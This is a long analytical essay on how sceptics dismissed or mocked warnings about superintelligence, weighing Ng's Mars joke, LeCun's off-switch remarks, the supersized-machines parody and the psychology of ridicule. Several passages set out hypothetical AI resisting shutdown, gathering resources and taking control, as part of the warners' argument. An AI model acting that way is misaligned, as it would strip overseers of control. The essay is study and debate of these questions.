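# How Scientists and Commentators Have Dismissed or Ridiculed Warnings About Superintelligence

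## What the warnings say and what counts as ridicule

Superintelligence usually means a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking. Since the nineteenth century a few writers, and later some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, have warned that such machines could take control from people or wipe them out. Other people, many of them experts on computing, have rejected the warnings. Some gave detailed reasons, while others laughed, compared the warners to film characters, or asked what the warners stood to gain. Judging these reactions fairly requires knowing what the warners claim, because a joke that addresses the claim can look much like one that doesn't.

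The warnings concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in a 2002 essay. A future in which people survive but can never again shape their own affairs might therefore qualify. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, refines the extinction part of the definition. Humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because the universe runs down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition as needlessly narrow, because it excludes a disaster that brings mass suffering to the whole planet if humanity recovers. Someone can agree with that criticism and still think superintelligence is dangerous.

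### The core argument

Warners differ over dates, probabilities and remedies, but most of them rely on some version of the same short argument.

1. People may build machines that exceed them in most kinds of thinking.
2. A capable system pursues whatever goal it has, and greater intelligence does not by itself make that goal a kinder one.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system will tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
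4. Such a system could therefore ruin or kill people who are in its way, without any malice towards them.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave another reason to take the opening premise seriously, in a 1965 passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". The core argument doesn't depend on an explosion, but one would change how much time people have to notice and correct a mistake.

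The usual names for the premises about goals and sub-goals come from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like two axes at right angles, so nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any goal. This is a claim about what is possible. It does not predict that clever machines will have bad goals, or imply that engineers could easily install whichever goal they liked. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical essay about Bostrom's later book, misreads the thesis as a forecast of conflict when it explains "orthogonal to" as "at variance with" human goals.

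The other thesis is instrumental convergence. As IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explains it, agents with different final goals will "converge" on the same sub-goals because those sub-goals help with nearly everything. A machine that makes paperclips and one that computes the digits of pi would both do better with more electricity and more computers, and neither can work once it is switched off. The argument doesn't require a machine to hate people, and Quillette concedes that one without feelings could in theory destroy humanity in the single-minded pursuit of computing material.

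These four steps establish a possibility, but people who warn about superintelligence often claim more. Quillette's summary of Bostrom's case has fourteen steps, including a rapid intelligence explosion, a decisive advantage for the first superintelligence over everyone else, and doom as the very likely default. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that every such scenario is a long chain of if-then contingencies, and that one failure anywhere breaks it. If each of four steps has an even chance of holding, assuming the steps before it hold, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the result is about 66 per cent.

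The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, stresses that many separate routes lead to a dangerous machine, including someone building one on purpose. If a step in one route fails, the others remain open. Requiring many steps lowers the probability of disaster and having alternative routes raises it, so the disagreement is over how high the probability is, and whether a figure like 6 per cent is reassuring when the outcome is extinction.

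### The warnings from 1863 to 2025

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published an early version of the warning in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. Butler argued that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, and that people are therefore creating their own successors. He called for "war to the death" against every machine. He also predicted that machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would still need people to build and repair them. The letter, which discusses courtship between steam engines, is satirical, at least in tone.

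Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, returned to the idea on the radio in 1951. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote". In another talk that year, he cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* and said he expected machines to take control at some stage. He said people should feel greatly humbled even if they could keep machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments. Scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant all this.

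In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts, lists this one as wrong. Sceptics can fairly cite the error as a reason to doubt the warners' timing, but it doesn't show what such a machine would do once built.

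Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the same year that Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned newspaper readers about AI. Quillette credits the book, more than any other, with moving the worry from "silly" to "serious". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, went much further in 2025. They argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

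Butler reasoned from evolution, Good from machine design and Bostrom from goals. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the others.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose a warner claims that a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown. Here are four ways to answer, each with an invented example.

- A rebuttal names a premise of the claim and gives reasons against it. "A machine that does one job and then stops gains nothing by staying on, and engineers can build every powerful system that way."
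- Disagreement about priority leaves the claim standing and disputes how much attention it deserves. "Maybe it would, but nobody will build one for fifty years, and people whom software wrongly refuses a loan need help now."
- Dismissal without argument rejects the claim and offers no reason. "That is simply nonsense."
- Ridicule treats the claim as laughable, so that it seems to need no answer. "Better be nice to the toaster, then, before it hides its plug."

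Many sceptics offer serious rebuttals, and some phrase them as jokes, so a single remark often mixes argument with ridicule. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has argued that evolution gave people their urge to control resources and influence others, and that nobody has reason to build such urges into a machine. He added that the engineers in these warnings would have to be extremely talented to build the machine and "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out the safeguards. Without the mockery, his remark is still an objection to the premise about resources and shutdown. Yampolskiy quotes it and replies by citing the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who derives these drives from the logic of pursuing any goal. That reply works only if real systems pursue goals as consistently as the derivation assumes, which some AI safety researchers also doubt.

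Jokes can also contain arguments. GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a commentary from the Boston public broadcaster, called the danger an "Artificial Problem". (The singularity is another name for the moment when machines surpass people.) Its reason was that nobody had yet made a system that was even a little intelligent. That was a clear rebuttal, but progress in AI has since made it outdated. Quillette described AI as "subcat" in its values, arguing that a machine without feelings could not value novelty or make genuine discoveries. This claim can also be tested, and the new mathematics that AI systems have produced is evidence against the part about discovery.

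People who warn about superintelligence also dismiss opposing arguments. In 1950 Turing considered the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and judged it too insubstantial to need refuting. Yampolskiy lists several arguments by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski by title only, because he considers them too weak to describe.

### Yampolskiy's classification of the sceptics

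Yampolskiy's 2021 paper offers what was, to his knowledge, the first taxonomy of objections to AI risk. It also classifies the sceptics. He describes some as outsiders to the field and others as "wrong experts", AI researchers who know how to build systems but have not studied their safety, much as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. Other groups are professional sceptics and people who have not read the literature or have met only weak versions of the argument. The rest have a conflict of interest, such as a salary that depends on AI, or some other bias.

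The objections themselves number 35, leaving aside a catch-all for the rest, and fall into six classes.

| Class | An objection in it | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is centuries away, so work on it now is a waste | Safety methods may take even longer, and the machine may come sooner |
| Technical | People can always turn it off | Computer viruses are feeble hostile programs, and nobody can simply turn those off |
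| AI safety | Nobody can study safety before the machine exists | Researchers have already published a good deal of such work |
| Ethical | If smarter beings replace humanity, so much the better | Most people do not agree to that |
| Biased | Safety researchers do not write code | Nobody needs laboratory experience to see the danger of biological weapons |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent the problem | Laws against hacking and spam have worked badly |

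The list is useful because it covers a wide range of objections and shows how many of them include a specific premise. The replies vary in quality. A virus is hard to turn off because it has copied itself onto many machines, so the comparison helps only if a superintelligence could do the same. Published safety research shows that such work is possible, but not that it will succeed.

Yampolskiy is a proponent of the warnings, and he discloses in the acknowledgements that a safety researcher gains when the field flourishes. His position also shows in his vocabulary, which he borrows from writing on climate change denial. He defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". That consensus is chiefly among the AI safety community, whose members mostly joined because they were worried. Yet when sceptics point out that most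 AI researchers are not worried, Yampolskiy lists the point under "biased objections" and replies that nobody settles facts by a vote. This is inconsistent, because his definition of denial relies on expert agreement as evidence.

The paper recommends the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker, and keeps "denial" for people who reject even the risks of existing systems. But its example of deniers is a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the subject and reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, which makes its members sceptics by Yampolskiy's own definition.

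Yampolskiy's classification of sceptics also has no category for people who have read the best arguments carefully and still disagree. The paper suggests that an intelligent person could hardly disagree after such a reading, although Yampolskiy calls sceptics smart and ethical and credits early doubters with curbing the field's wild optimism.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a much longer survey with the same main title, extends the collection and sorts it by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". With headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion", readers see the verdict before the argument. One part of the "miscellaneous" group is labelled "Clueless". Some of the survey's answers to sceptics are good. Shermer argues that computers lack the aggression needed to wipe anyone out, and the survey quotes the reply that a heat-seeking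 missile feels no aggression either but still steers towards its target. Other answers do little more than assert that the sceptic is wrong.

The same survey describes a selection effect that bears on the claim that a sharp reader is bound to agree. People who find the opening arguments unconvincing tend to stop reading, so most of those who reach the deeper arguments were already persuaded by the opening ones. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy use this to explain why weak objections persist in public. It explains equally well why experts on the literature tend to believe it, whether or not the literature is right.

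*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three sceptical arguments from public debate in their most plausible form and then criticises them. The arguments are that talk of extinction distracts from other harms, that the real danger lies in human frailty, and that people will have many checkpoints at which to intervene. The paper does not attribute the premises to particular people or ask why anyone holds them. This approach leaves out motives and expertise, which can matter when a reader has to decide whom to trust, but it separates the question of whether an objection is sound from the question of who raised it. The two surveys conflate these questions.

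## How jokes and mocking comparisons work as arguments

A joke about a warning usually compares it to something everyone already finds silly and leaves the audience to work out how the two are alike. Often they are alike in some way, and once somebody states the similarity, the joke becomes an argument by analogy, which can be good or bad.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known example comes from Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the site Robohub carried on 27 February 2015, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that hundreds of years from now people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not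 productive to work on that right now".

He used the comparison again that year on stage in San Jose, at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven later wrote that Ng "laughed off the entire idea" there, in an article reproduced in full by Low (2023), in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. By March 2016, when Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported it from another conference, the line had shrunk to a single sentence: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." The short version is funnier, but it leaves out the reasons. The interview suggests an argument like this:

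1. Dangerous AI is very far off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years.
2. Nobody knows how to do useful work on the problem yet.
3. Worrying about it now is therefore a waste of effort.

Ng supported the long timescale by pointing to machine translation. Systems in 2015 were trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His observation was fair, and language models still learn from far more text than anyone could read, but they now translate well. Inefficient learning was therefore a poor guide to how soon machines would become capable.

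Ng was also less sure of the timescale than the joke implies. He told the interviewer he didn't know whether it would be hundreds of years or thousands. When asked about the next forty years, he talked about missing algorithms and, as the interviewer pointed out, didn't answer the question. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, a written answer that repeats the Mars line, Ng added that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come. If that is true, nobody can be confident that the important ones are centuries away.

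The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. This is a good answer to "it's far away", but a weaker one to "nobody can do anything useful yet", because an asteroid follows a known orbit under known physics, while in 2015 nobody knew how a dangerously capable machine would be likely to work. A defender of Ng could agree that preparation takes decades but doubt that starting so early would be useful.

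Russell also noticed an unstated premise in Ng's comparison. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody expects to move billions of people there, whereas people were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. Russell prefers to compare AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. Everybody knows that people die without air, but his comparison assumes that superintelligence would be deadly too, which is the point in dispute.

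The two comparisons also differ in how much notice people would get. A planet fills up slowly and visibly, so its inhabitants would have generations to respond. Ng's picture may seem fair on this point to people who expect AI to progress gradually, but it won't to those who expect an intelligence explosion.

Ng's joke also refers to AI "turning evil". He said he saw no path for today's software to turn evil, and that most people he talked to didn't think they were on a path to sentience. Bostrom and Russell's core argument requires neither malice nor sentience, so on this point Ng was joking about a different claim from theirs.

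### Ng's letter of 2023

Ng (2023) does not use the Mars comparison in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter he wrote to his readers in June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. He says that he struggles to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of human extinction. He accepts other risks, including bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but argues that the benefits to health, safety and education outweigh them.

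Ng then cites other critics. Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, described a large, quiet majority in AI that builds useful software and doesn't share the fears of the "loud" safety crowd. The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Matteo Wong said that talk of doom diverts attention from more immediate problems. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. Ng adds examples from a website that collects them, including fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

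These examples work much like the Mars joke, but they have the advantage that people really held the fears. But a website that collects foolish fears omits the well-founded ones. Someone else could compile an equally one-sided list of early worries about asbestos and leaded petrol. To learn how often alarm about a technology proves justified, one would need both lists and some idea of what each leaves out.

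Ng's main argument is that he can't find a route from AI to extinction. The strength of that argument depends on how hard he has looked, which he seems to have recognised. He wrote that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", especially given his respect for some of the people who were worried, and he asked readers to suggest people he should speak to. He told Heaven in the same month that rapid progress had led scientists to rethink the risks, though he still struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction. His opinion on extinction had not changed much since 2015, but a critic can answer the letter, unlike the joke, with a plausible account of how extinction would happen.

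### Three remarks from June 2023

Other prominent people were blunter that month. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven quoted three of them within a few lines: Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Quoted so briefly, all three remarks look like ridicule, but two of them came from longer statements elsewhere that contain more argument.

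At a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that machines smarter than people would take over "preposterously ridiculous" and "a projection of human nature on machines" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. They would run in a data centre with an off switch, he said, and if people realised that a design was unsafe they just wouldn't build it. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented turbojets yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

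Russell had answered the point about the switch four years earlier, arguing that a superintelligent machine would foresee that people might use it and guard against that. Russell wrote that relying on the switch is like planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by putting stones on the right squares. Like Omohundro's derivation, Russell's argument assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently, which LeCun could dispute.

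The turbojet comparison is better than the Mars one because it concerns a real technology and includes a reason why early safety work is hard. Engineers can't fix a machine's faults before they know its design. But they made jet engines safe partly by running them until they failed, then trying again. People who warn about superintelligence think the first serious failure might leave nobody able to try again. "You just don't build it" also works only if every developer recognises the danger in time and stops.

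TechSpot reports that LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the threat was "complete B.S.", because language models lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Later models have weakened his claims about reasoning and planning. Even in 2024, his claims concerned whether language models would become dangerous, which is a narrower question than whether any machine could.

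Gomez told the Financial Times that it was absurd to spend "all of our time" debating a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Mollman (2023) gives the full sentence in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*, but Heaven's shorter quotation leaves out the word "all". That word makes the claim hard to dispute, since hardly anybody wants public debate to be entirely about extinction. Gomez also considered a takeover exceptionally improbable, but the reasons Mollman reports for his ridicule are mostly about priorities. Gomez was worried about armies of fake accounts that make an opinion look like consensus, and about chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

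Whittaker told Heaven that there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950, and that "ghost stories are contagious". In the full text that Low reproduces, she also called the fear "much closer to an article of faith" than to scientific discourse. She seems to be arguing that belief in the risk has spread without new evidence, so something else must be spreading it.

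Her comparison with 1950 doesn't hold for the premise that people may build machines more capable than themselves. Nobody then had a machine that could hold a conversation, and each gain in ability since is at least some evidence that more will follow. Her criticism was stronger in 2023 against the claim that such machines would act against people, because much of the case for it was theoretical. She pointed out that a chatbot's fluency makes people readier to believe that it "could also do XYZ", a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way. In a passage Heaven quotes, Karina Vold, a philosopher who signed the extinction statement, concedes that arguments for such a catastrophe have to be theoretical because it has no precedent, and that guesses about how or when it might happen are subjective.

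The ghost-story comparison also explains why people might believe the warnings even if they were false, because exciting stories spread. But a true warning of extinction would be exciting too, so this explanation doesn't show that the warnings are false.

### When strangeness is evidence

Calling a claim "ridiculous" or "absurd" is most persuasive to people who already find it strange. The absurdity heuristic, which Yudkowsky discussed in a 2007 essay, is the habit of judging a claim false because it sounds strange. This mental shortcut is often sensible, because most people who announce a perpetual-motion machine, for example, are wrong, and nobody has time to examine every odd claim.

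How much a claim's strangeness should lower a listener's confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the share of true claims that sound strange divided by the share of false claims that do. Suppose that in some field 20 per cent of true claims sound strange and 80 per cent of false ones do. The ratio is then one to four, so a listener who began at even odds should lower the chance that a strange claim is true from 50 to 20 per cent. A good argument for the claim could still raise that figure.

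Someone in 1900 would have found a correct description of today's technology very odd. Perhaps 70 per cent of true forecasts about technology a century ahead would therefore sound strange, against 80 per cent of false ones. (These numbers are invented too.) On hearing a strange forecast, the same listener should lower their confidence in it only from 50 per cent to about 47. Strangeness is good evidence against a claim when a person's sense of what is normal comes from long experience of similar cases or from a well-tested theory, but it misleads when the case is so new that even the right answer would sound peculiar.

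Russell's favourite example, which he gives in Scientific American, comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the most eminent physicists of his time, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can misjudge what is absurd even in their own field, but not how often they do, because people retell it precisely because Rutherford turned out to be wrong.

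None of this makes a strange forecast likely. Many strange futures are imaginable and at most one can happen, so a detailed story about any of them needs its own support. A sceptic can object to a long, detailed scenario on those grounds without mentioning how strange it sounds.

### Supersized machines

People who take the warnings seriously have also used mockery. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), released on 1 April 2017, offers seven "proofs" that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. Several of its nine authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. The paper is a parody throughout, with references to *Godzilla* and a footnote admitting that lamp posts already exceed people "in narrow dimensions". Most of the jokes closely resemble familiar objections to superintelligence,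 though the paper names no targets.

| Mock argument about size | Objection it resembles |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands how a body grows, so nobody can build anything larger | Nobody understands the brain well enough to build something cleverer |
| Height, weight and volume all differ, so "human-level largeness" means nothing | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
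| People can stand on one another's shoulders, so human size has no limit | Human understanding has no limit, so nothing could exceed it |
| Evolution taught people to fear big things, so the fear is baseless | The fear of AI is a product of human psychology |
| A machine plus a person is always larger than the machine alone | People and machines together will always outdo machines |
| No machine can be "larger than life" | No machine can be conscious, or really think |
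| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule it out | The same two ideas show that minds do what machines can't |

The row on psychology seems to echo the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who has written of "alpha-male psychology" in stories about AI. The row on dimensions matches an argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, which Russell answers without a parody. Russell writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's standard nobody could call people smarter than chimpanzees. That would not help chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it.

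Ng's comparison fails unless AI is like Mars in certain factual ways, but Garfinkel and colleagues' parody only has to match the form of the argument it mocks. If "there are many ways to measure X, so no machine can have more X than a person" leads to a plainly false conclusion when X is size, then that form of reasoning is unreliable, and anyone who applies it to intelligence has to give some further reason for the conclusion. Philosophers often refute arguments this way.

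The method is limited because readers already know that cranes are bigger than people, whereas nobody in 2017 could point to a superintelligent machine. Refuting seven proofs that superintelligence is impossible also doesn't show that it is likely or near, let alone dangerous. Many sceptics claim only that it is a long way off. Garfinkel and colleagues respond in a deadpan footnote that people who worry about supersized machines often accept that the machines are unlikely to arrive soon, but think it worth preparing for distant or improbable events. They compare this "provocative" attitude with support for seatbelts.

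### Ridicule as a chosen method

Unlike most people who mock the warnings, Emily Bender, whom Ng cited, and the sociologist Alex Hanna present mockery as a method. Their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, is named after an American television show whose hosts heckle bad films. On it, they read out and heckle papers, press releases and opinion pieces about AI. They call this "ridicule as praxis" (praxis means theory put into practice) and recommend it in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

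Bender and Hanna argue that much of the talk about AI is hype, which draws its power from awe. In their view, answering it solemnly concedes too much, because that treats a sales pitch as a scientific claim, while laughing at it helps people feel entitled to question it. They count predictions of doom as hype along with predictions of utopia, because both assume the software has powers that Bender and Hanna think it lacks. They also prefer deflating names, such as "synthetic text extruding machine" for a chatbot.

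Reading a text aloud and laughing at it is a reasonable way to treat a claim that has only prestige behind it. When the hosts object to particular sentences, listeners can hear what the objection is about, which a one-line joke doesn't let them do. But the hosts judge something to be hype before they laugh at it, and laughing doesn't test that judgement, since a sound argument treated the same way would get laughs too.

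### What watching ridicule does to onlookers

Psychologists have some evidence on how ridicule affects people who merely watch it. Leslie Janes and James Olson published two experiments on this in 2000 and named the effect "jeer pressure". They describe both again, with a third, in Janes and Olson, in *Is It You or Is It Me?*

In the opening experiment, participants watched one of three eight-minute videos of a stand-up comedian. He told insulting jokes about another man in one, the same jokes about himself in another, and jokes with no target in the third. Participants then rated how funny four cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed ratings from "previous participants". The experimenters had invented those ratings in reverse order, so the funniest cartoons had the lowest scores. People who had watched the comedian ridicule someone else followed the false ratings more closely than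 either of the other groups.

They also played a ring-toss game more cautiously. More of them stood either very close to the peg, where they could hardly miss, or so far away that missing would not be embarrassing. Psychologists interpret both choices as signs of a fear of failure. There was no difference in creativity when participants were asked to think of unusual uses for a brick.

The other experiment from 2000 replaced the comedian with a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre, in which an assistant mocked the instructor's mistakes, the instructor mocked himself, or nobody mocked anyone. Conformity and fear of failure rose again in the group that saw the assistant's mockery. Janes and Olson also timed how fast participants recognised 40 real words mixed with 40 invented ones. The same group was quicker to recognise words about rejection, such as "humiliated", which suggests that rejection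 was on their minds. Statistically, these thoughts accounted for the group's fear of failure but not for its conformity, so it remains unclear why onlookers conformed. Janes and Olson suggest that they may simply have wanted to avoid standing out.

None of these experiments was about AI, and rating cartoons is very different from deciding whether to voice a doubt at a conference. Janes and Olson's summary reports the direction of each result but not its size. The tyre experiment replicates the comedy one, but the same researchers ran both. A later paper by Janes and Olson, *Humor as an abrasive or a lubricant in social situations* (2015), appears to discuss the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

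Janes and Olson describe a 1981 study in which university students received either a handout with cartoons ridiculing people who skipped the course reading, a handout that insulted such people without humour, or a gentle reminder. The students who received the cartoons did best on a surprise quiz. Janes and Olson suggest that ridicule may work better than insult because a target who retaliates looks like a poor sport. Shame may also teach onlookers what a group expects. In *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, Schaumberg and Skowronek (2024) tested whether people infer a group's rules from another person's display of shame and then become more likely to follow them.

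But changing what people do is different from changing what they think. In experiments that Olson and two other colleagues published in 1999, hearing disparaging jokes about men or lawyers didn't make people think worse of those groups. This may not carry over to AI, but if it does, jokes about the warnings might make listeners less willing to voice a worry without making them less worried.

Jeer pressure can also work against either side of a debate. The participants moved towards what they believed other people thought, even when it was plainly wrong. Mockery would push a newcomer towards silence about extinction in a laboratory where most people find such talk silly, and would put the same pressure on a sceptic where most colleagues are worried.

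## Disputes over who is qualified to warn

People who don't ridicule a warning may still ask what the person giving it knows about the field. The question is reasonable, because few listeners can check the arguments themselves. But to answer it, they have to decide which field the warning belongs to, and scientists often have professional reasons to prefer one answer.

### How scientists draw boundaries

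In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science when they speak to the public. He found that they credit science with whichever qualities a particular rival seems to lack. He called this boundary-work and described three uses of it.

Scientists use boundary-work, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for drawing lines between science and non-science, to extend their authority into areas that other professions claim. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money and a place in education for science, and he had to compete with clergymen and engineers for both. He described science as useful and faithful to observed facts when he compared it with religion. When he compared it with engineering, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing even if nobody could use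 the results. Gieryn considers both descriptions accurate, so he doesn't accuse Tyndall of lying.

Scientists also use disputes over qualifications to expel rivals. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, and the public took some of them for legitimate scientists. Their opponents, led by the city's anatomists, objected that the theory was too vague to test and that only trained people could judge it. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged the leading phrenologist, George Combe, to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe replied that the experts couldn't judge fairly because they had already shown their contempt, and he compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University refused him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenology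 section.

The remaining use is to protect scientists' autonomy. In 1982 American officials worried that open research was helping the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that universities produced basic knowledge and that the damaging leaks came from other sources, such as equipment sales and espionage. But when the panel discussed funding, it credited basic research with much of America's lead in technology.

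Gieryn explains what scientists gain by drawing a boundary between science and non-science, but not whether they draw it in the right place. Anatomists protected their authority by excluding phrenology from science, and phrenology was also wrong. So showing that critics of superintelligence warnings are protecting their authority doesn't answer their objections.

### Expertise and trespassing

In a 2002 paper and their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans classified experts by what they can do instead of by their titles. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work. People with interactional expertise can't, but they have talked with practitioners long enough to discuss it as an insider would. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, tested his own interactional expertise. He and a physicist answered the same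 questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

Collins and Evans also described referred expertise, which people gain in one field and apply in another. Someone who has managed one large physics project knows something about how another might go wrong, even without understanding its physics. People without credentials can also have relevant knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident, sheep farmers in Cumbria knew things about local grazing that government scientists needed but ignored.

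In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discussed epistemic trespassing, which means judging questions in a field where one lacks expertise. Experts do this too, often because success in their own field has made them confident. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. But many questions need evidence and skills from several fields, so nearly everyone who tries to answer them trespasses somewhere. Ballantyne recommends modesty and collaboration. He also examines the excuses trespassers offer, including two that come up in arguments about AI: that their skills transfer to the new field, and that the new field has no real experts.

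### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Time, he went from a "longhair" to a prophet whom hard-headed businessmen listened to within three years. He thought he had a duty to speak, and his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), describes his decision to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology.

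Wiener's (1960) *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* began with people who had "pooh-poohed" the danger. They believed that only what people had put into a machine could come out of it, so people could always step in and change what it did. Wiener blamed this belief on an imperfect understanding of modern machines.

Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighting features of the board, such as the number of pieces, and picked the move with the highest score. Instead of keeping the weights fixed, as a simpler program would, it reviewed past games and adjusted them to match what had won. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have completely effective control over them.

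Wiener saw two ways that relying on machines could end badly. The first was speed, because people might be able to stop a machine in principle but learn too late that they needed to. He compared this to ataxia, in which patients have working muscles but can't stand because they get no signals about where their limbs are. The second was a badly chosen purpose. The owner of a bottle factory who programmed it for maximum output could go bankrupt, with a mountain of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener wrote that people therefore needed to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

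The checkers program had beaten Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote it. He answered in *Science* that September, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, barring rare malfunctions, nothing comes out that hasn't been put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He added that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

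Samuel had contributory expertise on the checkers program in dispute, and he was right that it had no desires. But Wiener's factory has no desires either, since it does exactly what its owner specified. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also close to the sub-goals in Bostrom's later argument. Samuel and Wiener disagreed over whether programmers would foresee the consequences of their instructions in time. Knowing how the checkers program worked gave Samuel no special authority on that question, and Wiener had spent much of his career on how control systems fail when feedback arrives late.

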